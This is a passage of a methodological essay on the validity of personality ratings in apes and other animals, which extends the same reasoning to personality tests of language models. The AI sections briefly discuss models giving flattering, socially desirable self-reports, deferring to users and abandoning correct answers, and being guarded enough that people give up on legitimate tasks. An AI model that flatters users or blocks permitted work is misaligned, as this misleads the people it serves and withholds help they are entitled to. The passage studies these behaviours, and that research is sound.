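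In *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, Uher and Asendorpf (2008) measured 20 apes' behavior directly and also collected two kinds of ratings, one using trait adjectives and the other using descriptions of behavior. The three methods agreed substantially, which supports the ratings. But 20 animals are too few for Campbell and Fiske's comparisons of same-trait and different-trait correlations. With 20, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .45 runs from .01 to .74, and around .10 it runs from −.36 to .52. A same-trait correlation would have to be much larger than a different-trait one before anyone could be confident of the difference.

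Uher later became much more critical of ratings. In *Observations versus assessments of personality*, Uher and Visalberghi (2016) studied 20 traits in 150 capuchin monkeys. They took 146 measurements of the monkeys' behavior in 17 situations and had 49 people rate the traits using both adjectives and verbs that describe behavior. The ratings differed from the observations in ways that Uher and Visalberghi attribute to stereotypes and to how people form impressions. Raters also understood the same items differently. Uher and Visalberghi argue that ratings can't capture behavior or produce scientific measurements at all, and that this helps explain why findings from ratings often fail to replicate.

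If raters understand "bold" differently, researchers can define it more clearly or average over more raters, then check whether the ratings match behavior better. The argument that ratings can't be measurements is philosophical, and no correlation could settle it, but a zoo can use the ratings without settling it. If boldness ratings correlate more strongly with bold acts than with sociable ones, they contain useful information about boldness.

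Researchers who use personality ratings tend to defend them by showing that they predict outcomes. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, a study of male chimpanzees at Gombe, concludes that ratings are valid because they are related to rank and reproductive success. This is good evidence that ratings contain more than the raters' stereotypes. It addresses the worry about a halo effect only if particular traits predict particular outcomes, because if raters simply thought well of successful males, every favorable trait would appear to predict success.

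### Two questionnaires answered by one model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 18 language models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44.

A model that gives the same answers every time has no variation to correlate, so the researchers varied the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies (one mentioned liking to remodel homes) with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 prompt profiles. They gave the model both questionnaires with every profile. They presented the items one at a time, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

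The table shows some of the results. The different-trait column gives the average absolute correlation between a trait on one questionnaire and each of the other traits on the second. A base model is one that has not been further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
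| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | .03 | −.02 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required an average difference of at least .40 for discriminant validity. Seven of the 12 instruction-tuned models and none of the six base models met this standard. Larger models generally did better. Convergent validity alone isn't enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two extraversion scores, for example, may agree very well, but its scores on supposedly different traits also agree with each other.

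The results are far from showing that GPT-4o has five distinct traits, partly because each correlation is across prompt profiles within one model. The 1,250 profiles aren't separate subjects either, because each biography appears in 25 of them. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves say this kind of variation isn't random enough for conventional factor analysis, though they did one as an exploration.

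It is also doubtful that the two questionnaires count as two methods. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between measures of a trait that use very similar methods, and validity as agreement between measures that use very different ones, with no sharp line between the two. The questionnaires come from different research traditions, and one is much longer. But both consist of statements about oneself rated on a five-point scale, and the same model answered both with the same prompt profile. If one way of presenting the options makes a model choose higher numbers, its scores rise on both.

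The same-trait correlations of .80 to .90 are therefore closer to reliability than to validity. The questionnaires also contain similar statements, and Yanitski and Westbury's embedding model recovered part of the Big Five from wording alone. The researchers compared the scores with 11 further measures of traits such as aggression and creativity, but these were also questionnaires.

In one study, researchers came closer to using a second method when they told models how strongly to show each trait and then had them write social media posts. They report that the instructions affected the posts. But the instructions contained trait words such as "talkative", and a model could follow them like an actor, both in the questionnaire and in the posts. The results may therefore tell us nothing about how the model tends to behave when it isn't given a part.

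### Socially desirable answers

A person who wants to look good on a questionnaire will claim to be friendly, hardworking and calm. This is a method effect because it comes from self-description, and it resembles a halo effect in which the subject is also the rater. Contreras cites work by Salecha and colleagues (2024) as evidence that language models also give socially desirable answers, and that this bias is stronger in more capable models.

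Serapio-García and colleagues' results fit this. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models scored high on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and low on neuroticism. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), its median agreeableness score on the shorter questionnaire rose from 3.33 to 3.89, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.75 to 2.38.

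High scores alone don't affect a correlation, but it does change if some prompts bring out more flattering answers than others. Suppose that 40 percent of the variance in each score comes from the trait, 40 percent from how flattering the answers are, and 20 percent from error. Measures of the same trait will correlate at .80 and measures of different traits at .40, ignoring sign. Those are almost exactly the figures for Llama 2-Chat 70B. This match doesn't prove that flattering answers are the cause, because the traits may really be related in the characters that the model plays. But the trait could account for only half of a .80 correlation between two questionnaires, or less if similar wording also raises it.

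Whether to treat the flattering answers as an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Campbell and Fiske point out that a response habit one researcher doesn't want may be the trait another wants to measure. A company might reasonably want to know how much its chatbot flatters itself, but it shouldn't label the result "agreeableness".

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found another method effect. Questionnaires usually include statements describing both ends of a trait, so someone who agrees that she is extraverted should disagree that she is introverted. The language models they tested often agreed with both.

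To measure the tendency to agree with any statement, the researchers reversed the scores on the opposite statements, so that a high number always meant more of the trait. They then subtracted the average for those statements from the average for the ordinary ones. A respondent who answers consistently scores about zero, and a program that answers "strongly agree" to everything scores 4. The average among more than a million people was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which is very unusual for a person. GPT-4 scored 0.6, a larger bias than 89 percent of people had, so it might have been within the normal range.

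If a scale has equal numbers of statements describing the high and low ends of a trait, a model's bias toward agreeing largely cancels out of the average, but the average can hide uninformative answers. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "talkative" and "quiet" gets a 4 and a reversed 2, which average to 3. It looks moderately extraverted, although its answers give no evidence about its extraversion. If most of a scale's statements describe the high end of the trait, the bias raises the score. Two such scales will then correlate whenever some prompts make the model more likely to agree than others do, whatever traits the scales are supposed to measure.

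Sühr and colleagues also tested whether the five human factors fit the models' answers to a 60-item questionnaire. Before comparing a model's extraversion score with a person's, researchers need to know that the statements relate to extraversion in the same way for both, a property called measurement invariance. The models answered as 100 different personas and, in a further test, without personas but with the first answer fixed in advance. No model's answers separated cleanly into the five factors in any of the tests.

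On a fit index where .95 or more is acceptable, the five-factor model scored .58 for GPT-4 when it could see its earlier answers, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2. It scored only .71 for people on a similar questionnaire, so the standard is hard to meet and GPT-4's shortfall is less serious than it first appears. Each test also had only 100 sets of answers, which is few for 60 items. Still, Llama 2's answers fit the model very poorly despite a Cronbach's alpha of .94, which would have looked excellent on its own.

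Serapio-García and colleagues got a better result from their exploratory analysis. More than 72 percent of the items fell on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45 percent did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer questionnaire may be more reliable or that the PaLM models may be better at imitating people. Larger models could do better for either reason, and neither would show that a model's own behavior divides into the same five traits.

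### Comparing self-report, human ratings and counts

Contreras's study of 25 models comes closest to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind, because it used several methods to compare one model with another. These are the same-trait correlations between methods:

| Trait | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
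| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well, but the models' questionnaire answers agreed with neither. The clearest evidence against the questionnaire comes from guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Models that described themselves as verbose also wrote hardly more words than the others (.12).

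Contreras found that even two kinds of self-report disagreed. Direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07). The agreement between Serapio-García and colleagues' two questionnaires may therefore be partly due to their shared format.

Responsiveness, a broad trait that resembles being a good assistant, is the exception to the pattern. Its questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with the LLM judges' ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18). The judges' ratings correlated .59 with people's. If all three methods measured a single thing and nothing else linked them, the correlation between the questionnaire and people should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The shortfall suggests that the questionnaire scores and the judges' ratings both reflect something that people's ratings don't, such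 as an idea of what a good assistant says. But with only 25 models, Contreras could not rule out chance. If the effect is real, a company that checked its chatbot's self-description only against LLM judges would be too confident in it.

Both the people and the judges in this study rated each response on all five traits, so they could have given a response they liked high marks on every trait. Having a different group of raters score each trait, much as in Romer and Revelle's ideal procedure, would prevent this. The researcher could then fill in the whole matrix and check, for example, whether guardedness ratings correlate more strongly with refusals than with word counts. She would need many more than 25 models, because with 25 she couldn't reliably distinguish a correlation of .40 from one of .10.

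## Predicting later outcomes

Keepers usually rate a group of chimpanzees in the same year that coders film it. Both may therefore describe how the animals happened to behave that year, perhaps because a new dominant male had unsettled the group. Ratings that reflected only a temporary upset could hardly predict what happens to an animal ten years later. Psychologists call the ability to predict later outcomes predictive validity.

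### Why a later outcome is hard to explain away

Suppose a keeper rates a male chimpanzee as agreeable in 1995, and he lives until 2012. She can't have based her rating on how long he lived, because he was still alive when she made it. If someone else recorded the date of his death, her fondness for him didn't affect the record. "Agreeable" also doesn't mean long-lived, so a link between the two can't be true by definition.

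Many researchers treat prediction as the strongest test of a personality rating, but the evidence for primates is still limited. Weiss (2017), in *A human model for primate personality*, writes that reviews invariably find links between ratings and behavior. He thinks it is harder to draw firm conclusions about life outcomes because researchers have written less about them. In people, there is considerable evidence that personality predicts success at work, the stability of relationships, health and length of life.

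A failed prediction is weaker evidence about a rating's accuracy than a successful one. If chimpanzees' sociability ratings were unrelated to grooming, we would suspect the ratings. But ratings that failed to predict lifespan could still be accurate, because sociability may not affect lifespan.

A rating can predict later outcomes without measuring the trait it is named for. For example, if keepers' happiness ratings actually reflect how healthy an animal looks, they will still predict survival well.

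### How to read a hazard ratio

Researchers who study survival compare the hazard, which is the risk of dying in a given period among the animals still alive at its start. They can't just compare ages at death, because many of the animals are still alive when the study ends.

Suppose that 6 percent of the surviving less agreeable males die each year, compared with 4 percent of the surviving more agreeable ones. The hazard ratio is 4/6, or 0.67. After ten years, 54 of every 100 less agreeable males would still be alive, compared with 66 of every 100 more agreeable ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that agreeableness made no difference to the risk of dying, and a ratio above 1 would mean that more agreeable males were at greater risk.

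When a trait has a range of scores, researchers usually report the hazard ratio for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an animal's score and the average. If two animals of the same age differ by that much and the hazard ratio stays constant, the chance that the higher-rated one outlives the other is 1 / (1 + hazard ratio), or 60 percent for a ratio of 0.67.

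### Three studies of great apes

Weiss, Gartner and colleagues (2013, *Extraversion predicts longer survival in gorillas*) used zoo records of births and deaths to follow 283 captive gorillas from 1993 to 2011. People who knew the gorillas well had rated them on dominance, extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness. Only extraversion, which covered sociability, activity, play and curiosity, predicted longer survival.

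Weiss, Adams and King (2011), in *Happy orang-utans live longer lives*, followed 184 zoo orang-utans for about seven years, during which 31 died. Those that raters had rated higher in well-being lived longer. The gap in risk of death between orang-utans rated one standard deviation above average and those rated one standard deviation below was about the same as that from an 11-year difference in age.

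To compare this with a hazard ratio, we need to know how fast the risk of death rises with age. If the risk doubles every ten years, being 11 years older multiplies it by about 2.1, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.68 for each standard deviation of happiness. If it doubles every seven years, the hazard ratio is about 0.58.

The largest study, *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, covered 538 chimpanzees in zoos, research centers and a sanctuary in five countries. Keepers and researchers rated them between 1993 and 2010, and 187 had died by the follow-up in 2016 and 2017. Among the 216 males, the hazard ratio for death was 0.66 per standard deviation of agreeableness (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.89). If two males differed by one standard deviation in agreeableness, the more agreeable one would therefore outlive the other about 60 percent of the time (53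 to 67 percent across the confidence interval). That difference is useful across a population, but agreeableness is a weak predictor of how long any one male will live.

| Apes | Follow-up | What the researchers allowed for | What predicted longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 18 years | Age, sex, upbringing, moves between zoos | Extraversion |
| Orang-utans | About 7 years | Age, sex, species, moves between zoos | Rated happiness |
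| Chimpanzees | 7 to 24 years | Age, sex, birth in the wild, group of animals sampled | Agreeableness, in males only |

The gorilla controls in the table are those that the University of Edinburgh, where Weiss works, listed when it announced the result.

### Animals that are already ill

An animal with undiagnosed heart disease may play less and sit alone more, so its keeper may rate it as unsociable or unhappy. If the animal dies two years later, the rating will have predicted the death, but only because the disease caused both the rating and the death.

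Researchers can check whether existing illness explains a link between ratings and survival by leaving out deaths soon after the rating. Suppose that 10 of 100 low-rated animals and 2 of 100 high-rated ones are already ill when keepers rate them, and all 12 die within two years. Every other animal has a 4 percent chance of dying each year, whatever its rating, so the ratings don't predict deaths after the first two years.

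| | Low-rated animals | High-rated animals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in years 1 and 2 | 17 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Deaths in years 3 to 10 | 23 of 83 | 25 of 90 |

In the first two years, the low-rated animals seem much more likely to die. After that, 28 percent of each group die, so the trait itself has no effect on survival.

The biggest worry about the orang-utan study is that illness could explain its result. Of the orang-utans that died, 25 did so an average of only 3.4 years after being rated. In Live Science's *Happiness a Key to Long Life for Humans and Orangutans*, Weiss raises the possibility that an ape that seems unhappy may have an undetected illness. This is less of a problem for the chimpanzee and gorilla studies because they ran for much longer, and an illness at the time of rating is unlikely to explain a death fifteen years later. But the main chimpanzee analyses counted deaths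 from the day of the rating, so some early deaths from existing illness could still have contributed to the result.

According to *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, depression and people's own view of their health explain almost all of the link between happiness and mortality. This doesn't prove that happiness has no effect. Happiness may lengthen life by leading people to look after themselves better, and an analysis that holds health constant would remove that effect. An article in Discover describes a similar process in apes, in which long-term stress damages the bodies of unhappy animals.

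Weiss has said he would like to test whether people can make orang-utans happier. If the animals whose lives improved then outlived a comparison group, undetected illness could not fully explain the link between happiness and lifespan.

### Age and sex

Ratings can also predict survival because they reflect an animal's age. Young chimpanzees have much higher openness ratings than old ones and are less likely to die in the next ten years. Openness would therefore seem to protect against death even if it had no effect on survival.

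The chimpanzee researchers dealt with this in two ways. They counted each animal's survival from the age at which raters first assessed it. A chimpanzee first rated at 40 had to reach 40 to enter the study, so counting its earlier years would have made animals rated late in life look unusually hardy. The researchers also estimated the typical score at each age and used each animal's difference from it in the analysis.

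Among females, the hazard ratio for openness was 0.77 (0.59 to 0.99) before this adjustment and 0.82 (0.66 to 1.02) after it. The estimates are close, but the second is not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether openness protects females or is just higher in younger ones. For agreeableness in males, the adjustment made the link slightly stronger, with a hazard ratio of 0.61 (0.42 to 0.89).

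The researchers made the adjustment in response to peer review. In the published reviews of *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, one reviewer objected that they had dismissed a weak link between age and agreeableness because its p-value was .077, just short of significance. The reviewer was right that a confounder can matter without being significant, though in this case the main result held up.

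Sex needs similar care, because males and females may differ in both their ratings and their lifespans. The chimpanzee researchers dealt with this by analyzing the sexes separately, but their result depends on that split. In females, the hazard ratio for agreeableness was 1.12, slightly in the opposite direction from males. Averaging the male and female results gives about 0.86, with an interval of roughly 0.70 to 1.06. The researchers write that they hadn't necessarily expected to find the link only in males. The gap between the sexes is larger than chance would usually produce, but a new sample should confirm the link in males before anyone relies on it.

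### Raters who also look after the animals

In a zoo, the people who rate an animal often also feed it, notice its symptoms and influence its treatment. A vet can examine a calm male more easily than one that attacks people, so agreeable males may live longer because they get better care. The ratings would still be accurate, since the males really are agreeable. But the result would be weak evidence for the chimpanzee researchers' explanation that evolution favored the protective effects of low aggression and good social bonds in males.

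Favoritism is a more serious possibility. If keepers rate their favorites as agreeable and also watch them more closely for signs of illness, the ratings could predict survival without describing the animals accurately. A researcher could test this by collecting ratings from former keepers, or from keepers at an animal's previous zoo, who know the animal but no longer look after it.

### Many traits, few deaths

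The chimpanzee study tested six traits in each sex. If no trait had an effect and the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46 percent. The simplest correction divides the usual cutoff of .05 by the number of tests, which gives .004. Judging by its confidence interval, the result for agreeableness in males has a p-value of about .006, just above that cutoff. The researchers also used a decision tree, a method that searches all the traits for the split that best separates animals with different survival, and it also picked agreeableness in males. This is some reassurance that the finding doesn't depend on the method, but it isn't independent evidence because both analyses used the same deaths.

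Clear predictions made in advance would reduce the problem. The published paper predicts that extraversion, agreeableness, openness, neuroticism and conscientiousness go with longer lives, and dominance with shorter ones. But reviewers of the submitted version called its hypotheses unclear and "post hoc in nature", and asked for better ones. The researchers therefore seem to have finalized the predictions after they knew the results. Only the prediction about agreeableness clearly succeeded, and only in one sex.

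Earlier analyses of much the same animals also produced different results. *Longevity and personality in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Altschul, King and colleagues, 2016), a preprint covering almost 600 chimpanzees, reported a strong effect of extraversion and smaller effects of agreeableness and dominance. Altschul's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Chimpanzee personality and its relations with cognition and health*, reported an effect of agreeableness only. The 2018 paper found that agreeableness had an effect only in males and that extraversion and dominance had no effect.

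The result for agreeableness is the most believable because it is the only trait that appears in all three analyses. The disappearance of extraversion shows how much the choice of model matters. Ratings of the two traits may overlap, and if they do, a small change to a model that includes both can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. In the preprint, the two traits have coefficients with opposite signs, though Altschul and colleagues describe both as important for chimpanzee health.

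The number of deaths also limits what a survival study can detect, because animals that are still alive say little about who dies first. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, a study needs approximately:

deaths = (2.80 / ln(hazard ratio))²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the hazard ratio is for one standard deviation. Detecting a ratio of 0.66 requires about 45 deaths, and detecting a ratio of 0.80 requires about 158. With 25 deaths among rated animals, the orang-utan study could reliably detect only a ratio of about 0.57 or lower. If the true effect is smaller, a study of that size will usually detect it only when chance has exaggerated it, so the figure of 11 years may be too high.

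### Why the apes' results differ

Extraversion predicted survival in gorillas but not in chimpanzees, and agreeableness predicted survival in male chimpanzees but not in gorillas. The chimpanzee researchers suggest that the species' mating systems may explain why the extraversion results differ. One or two male gorillas have exclusive access to several females, whereas chimpanzees of both sexes mate with many partners. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and don't explain why it would make extraversion protect gorillas in particular.

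The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The confidence intervals for extraversion in chimpanzees run from 0.71 to 1.51 for males and from 0.80 to 1.67 for females, so they don't rule out a modest protective effect. Extraversion may also not be the same trait in both species, because in gorillas it includes curiosity, which in chimpanzees fits better with openness.

In studies of monkeys, more sociable baboons and female rhesus macaques also lived longer. Among female blue monkeys, this was true only of those with consistent bonds to the same groupmates. The chimpanzee researchers conclude that the quality of relationships matters, not their quantity, which would explain why agreeableness predicted survival and extraversion didn't. This is reasonable, but they had no measure of the chimpanzees' relationships and inferred their quality from the ratings.

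### Infection, illness and breeding

Survival takes decades to study and has many causes. Capitanio and colleagues (1999) studied a much narrower outcome, the immune response to simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), a relative of the virus that causes AIDS. They found that more sociable male rhesus macaques had a stronger response.

Infecting the animals on purpose removes some of the problems of the ape studies. Researchers who choose when an infection starts can collect the ratings first, so the disease can't affect the ratings. Every animal also gets the same virus, whereas apes in different zoos face different risks. And a keeper's opinion of a monkey is unlikely to change a laboratory measurement of its blood. A remaining rival explanation is that the sociable males were healthier from the start. Measuring their immune systems before the infection would test this.

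*Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates*, a review, lists several studies of everyday illness, with mixed results. In one study of laboratory rhesus macaques, none of four traits predicted how often the monkeys had diarrhea. But for chronic diarrhea in connection with moves to new housing, more confident monkeys were at higher risk, and gentle and nervous ones at lower risk. In another group of macaques, more confident and more anxious monkeys had fewer injuries, but no trait predicted the number of illnesses. These links need to be found again in new animals, because although we can think of a reason for each one, such as that anxious monkeys avoid fights, we could have explained the opposite results almost as easily.

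Nadja Wielebnowski's cheetah study (1999) has a clearer rationale. Chronic anxiety can interfere with reproduction, so tense and fearful cheetahs should breed less, and there is no reason to expect the same of other traits. Her results fit this prediction, since the cheetahs that hadn't bred stood out only on tenseness and fearfulness. A halo effect would probably have affected the other ratings too.

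Gosling and Vazire write that the ratings "predicted" breeding, but they describe a comparison of cheetahs that had bred with cheetahs that hadn't. Keepers would normally know which cheetahs had bred, and may call a female tense because they have seen her reject every male. Zoo staff also decide which cheetahs to put together, and may give fewer chances to an animal they think is nervous. In a stricter test, keepers would rate young cheetahs before anyone tried to breed them, and staff would then give each one the same number of chances to mate.

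### What counts as a later outcome for a language model

A chimpanzee can change between a rating and a later outcome, but a model version stays the same after release, so counting its refusals next month instead of today adds nothing in itself. A later outcome is informative only if the model meets users or tasks that the raters couldn't have seen, or if someone trains it further. Researchers also need to measure the trait before they observe the outcome.

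For a language model, the most direct outcome to predict is its behavior after release. Raters could judge from test transcripts how deferential a model is, and researchers could later count how often it abandons a correct answer when real users object. Companies have the conversations needed for this, and outside researchers could ask volunteers to share theirs.

Predictions about effects on users are harder to dismiss as circular, because those effects are further removed from the trait. Researchers could check whether people who had used a more deferential model for two months had become worse at spotting their own mistakes. They would have to assign people to models at random. Otherwise, people who dislike contradiction might choose deferential models, and a difference between users would look like an effect of the model.

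The third kind of outcome is how a model changes with further training. This is the closest parallel to the SIV study, because researchers can give every subject the same challenge. They could rate a set of open models, which anyone can download, and then train each one on the same conversations, in which an assistant always agrees with the user. They would predict that the models rated most deferential beforehand learn to flatter users fastest. They would have to adjust for each model's size and how much it flattered users before the extra training, as the ape studies adjusted for age.

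Correlations between trait scores and benchmark scores don't show that a trait score predicts later outcomes if researchers collect both at about the same time, as in Yost and colleagues' comparison of trait scores with TruthfulQA. Jung and colleagues compared questionnaires with the behavior of the same model versions, Contreras did the same with ratings, and neither tested a forecast. Kocielnik and colleagues came somewhat closer by putting the questions and the tasks in separate conversations, which shows whether a score carries over to another conversation. But the questions were about those same tasks, and nothing had happened to the models in between.

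A language model's rating can fail to predict its later behavior because the company acts on the rating, a problem with no close equivalent in animal research. If testers call a model too deferential and the company retrains it before release, users will meet a less deferential model, and the testers' accurate rating will look wrong. Researchers should therefore rate the exact version that users will get and record any later updates.

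An LLM judge's training data can also include the outcome its ratings are meant to predict. A judge trained after a model's release may have seen news stories or complaints that call the model a flatterer. Its ratings of old transcripts could then reflect those reports, just as a keeper's rating of a chimpanzee could be influenced by knowing when it died. The judge's training data should end before the model came out, or people who haven't used the model should do the rating.

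### A study that would test the forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether guardedness ratings predict how often people give up on legitimate tasks. In each model's first week, she has people rate it from transcripts, and she publishes her prediction. Over the next two months, volunteers use the models for their own work without knowing which one they have. A cautious model might still help people finish, so giving up is not part of what "guarded" means.

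If the true correlation is .50, the ratings have a reliability of .80 and the outcome has a reliability of .90, she should expect an observed correlation of about .42. By the usual calculation, she would need about 42 models to detect it. If she also tests four other traits to see whether guardedness is the only one that matters, she would need a stricter cutoff of .01 and about 60 models.

Contreras's results suggest that a reliability of .80 for guardedness takes about 90 human ratings per model, so 60 models would need about 5,400 ratings, roughly six times as many as Contreras collected. That is affordable, but finding 60 reasonably independent models is harder because several will come from the same developer. If she can find only 17 developers and treats each as one subject, she will reliably detect only correlations of about .63 or larger. If the true correlation is .50, she would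 observe one that large only by chance.

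## Looking for biological and internal correlates

A keeper's mistaken belief can bias ratings for years without changing the animal's DNA. If ratings correlate with a gene, a hormone or the structure of the brain, and the raters never saw those measurements, the raters' opinions are unlikely to have created the correlation. The immune responses in the SIV study of macaques were evidence of this kind.

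A correlation between a rating and a biological or internal measure doesn't show that the trait has the right name. Suppose the chimpanzees that keepers call sociable often share a version of some gene. The gene may only make them restless, so that they run into other chimpanzees more. A gene may also be linked to a rating without affecting behavior at all. If keepers call large males aggressive whatever the males do, and size runs in families, then ratings of aggressiveness will run in families too.

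### Do trait ratings run in families?

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between individuals. A parent passes on half its genes, so if a rated trait has a heritability of .24 and nothing else makes relatives alike, the ratings of parents and offspring should correlate at about .12. A researcher would need about 540 pairs to detect a correlation this small reliably. Studies of apes therefore use a statistical method called the animal model, which includes every known relationship in the pedigree.

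Estimates of how heritable chimpanzee personality traits are differ a good deal. In 2000, Weiss, King and Figueredo estimated the heritability of dominance at .63 among 145 zoo chimpanzees and found no evidence that the other five traits were heritable. In *Chimpanzee Personality and the Arginine Vasopressin Receptor 1A Genotype* (2016), Wilson, Weiss and colleagues studied 129 chimpanzees, most of them in Japan, and found that all six traits were heritable. Their estimates ranged from .14 for neuroticism to .44 for extraversion, with dominance at only .24. *Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees* reported that extraversion, agreeableness and dominance were heritable, but intellect and impulsivity were not. Dominance is the only trait that all three studies found to be heritable.

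Wilson and colleagues report that none of their credible intervals (ranges that should contain the true value with 95 percent probability) included zero. But their method allows only positive amounts of genetic variation, so the intervals couldn't have included zero even if a trait weren't heritable. The width of the intervals is more informative. The interval for extraversion is wide, from .10 to .76, partly because the researchers knew both parents of only 68 chimpanzees.

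Relatives also share mothers, groups and keepers, which can make them alike for reasons other than genes. In *Bonobo personality traits are heritable*, Staes, Weiss and colleagues (2016) initially estimated heritabilities of .17 to .31 for rated traits. When they adjusted for each animal's mother, group, age and sex, the estimates fell to .08 to .19. For coded behavior, they also adjusted for rank, and the estimates fell from .24–.58 to .06–.13.

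Keepers usually know which animals are related, and may expect a dominant female's daughter to be assertive. That expectation is less likely to affect counts of behavior, which were about as heritable as the ratings in the adjusted analyses. This suggests that the keepers didn't invent the family resemblance, though both sets of heritability estimates are low.

### Breeding mink for fearfulness

Selective breeding tests heritability more directly, because researchers choose which animals breed and check whether the trait changes in their descendants. Gosling and Vazire cite Hansen's 1996 work on more than 3,000 farm mink. Before selection, fewer than 30 percent of the mink reacted fearfully to human contact. After five or six generations of breeding for fearfulness, 90 percent did.

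If the tendency to react fearfully follows a bell curve among minks, and a mink reacts once its tendency passes a fixed point, the average tendency rose by at least 1.8 standard deviations. That is a far larger effect than anyone has found for a single gene in apes. But the study selected minks by their reactions to people, not by keepers' ratings. The label "fearful" also covered aggressive reactions, so Hansen could almost as well have called the trait hostility.

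### The vasopressin receptor gene

Vasopressin is a hormone that affects social behavior in many mammals, and the AVPR1A gene codes for one of its receptors. Many chimpanzees lack a stretch of DNA near this gene, so each of an animal's two copies is either long or short.

Hopkins and colleagues (2012) compared the ratings of 83 chimpanzees with and without a long copy of the gene, and Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014), in *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, did the same for 116. According to Wilson and colleagues' review, neither study found a significant overall difference between the two groups, but both found that the gene's effect depended on sex. In the 2012 study, males with a long copy were rated higher on dominance and lower on conscientiousness than females with one.

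Wilson and colleagues did not find this pattern. Of their 129 chimpanzees, 35 had at least one long copy, and none of the differences between the sexes depended significantly on the gene. Leaving out 19 orphaned chimpanzees in Guinea, and scoring dominance and conscientiousness the way Hopkins and colleagues had, did not change this result.

This failure is weak evidence against the earlier results. The standard error for the combined effect of sex and gene was about 0.40 standard deviations, so the study could reliably detect only effects of at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Its estimates for dominance and conscientiousness were in the same direction as those from 2012, but they were small and very uncertain. The earlier studies were smaller still, so chance may have exaggerated the effects they found.

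Wilson and colleagues found that chimpanzees without a long copy of the gene scored 0.45 standard deviations lower in conscientiousness. After the researchers adjusted for sex, the difference was 0.36 and no longer significant. In one of their models, these chimpanzees were also more extraverted, the opposite of what the researchers expected from a gene linked to social behavior.

Bonobos lack the large deletion near the gene, but the DNA there still varies in length. Staes and colleagues tested whether this variation was linked to six rated traits and four traits coded from behavior. The people who collected the ratings and codings did not know the genotypes. Bonobos with two long copies were rated as more attentive (p = .049) and showed less curiosity and exploration in coded behavior (p = .017). If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would produce at least two significant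 results about 9 percent of the time, and neither result meets the cutoff of .005 that corrects for ten tests. Staes and colleagues warn that the exploration result, which came from 43 animals, may be a false positive. Rated openness correlated strongly with the coded exploration trait, but it showed no significant link with the gene in 112 animals.

The link with attentiveness is perhaps more promising, because attentiveness in bonobos overlaps with conscientiousness in chimpanzees. But Staes and colleagues think keepers probably judge attentiveness by how the bonobos respond during training and feeding, so the gene might affect how interested an ape is in people. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which chimpanzees with a long copy scored higher on a trait called "smart". That trait's items were using coalitions, being groomed often and having play offers accepted, so it could equally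 have been called "popular".

Genome-wide studies, which search all the DNA for many small effects, would be a better way to find relevant genes, but Wilson and colleagues write that no one could collect enough great apes for such a study.

### Hormones and brain structure

Hormone levels change from hour to hour, so a single measurement of cortisol, a stress hormone, is a poor guide to an ape's usual stress. Researchers need samples from many days. Even then, a low-ranking ape may have high cortisol because others attack it, and keepers may rate it as timid for the same reason. A match between cortisol and the rating therefore doesn't necessarily show that the rating is accurate.

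Brain structure is more stable, but small studies can easily miss its links with ratings. The study of gray matter (brain tissue rich in nerve cell bodies) also tested whether chimpanzees followed another's cues about where to look. Those that passed had higher extraversion ratings. Passing accounted for 7.6 percent of the variation in ratings on one test and 3.4 percent on another, equivalent to correlations of about .28 and .18.

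Suppose that passing the test also correlated at .28 with the volume of some part of the brain. If the test were the only connection between that volume and extraversion, the two would correlate at only about .08, and researchers would need more than 1,200 chimpanzees to detect it. Directly comparing ratings with brain scans is better, but each additional brain region they examine raises the chance of a false positive.

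### How researchers build a persona vector

A language model has no genes or hormones, but anyone who runs an open model can record what happens inside it. At each layer of the network, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. In the model that Geng and colleagues studied, each list had 3,584 numbers.

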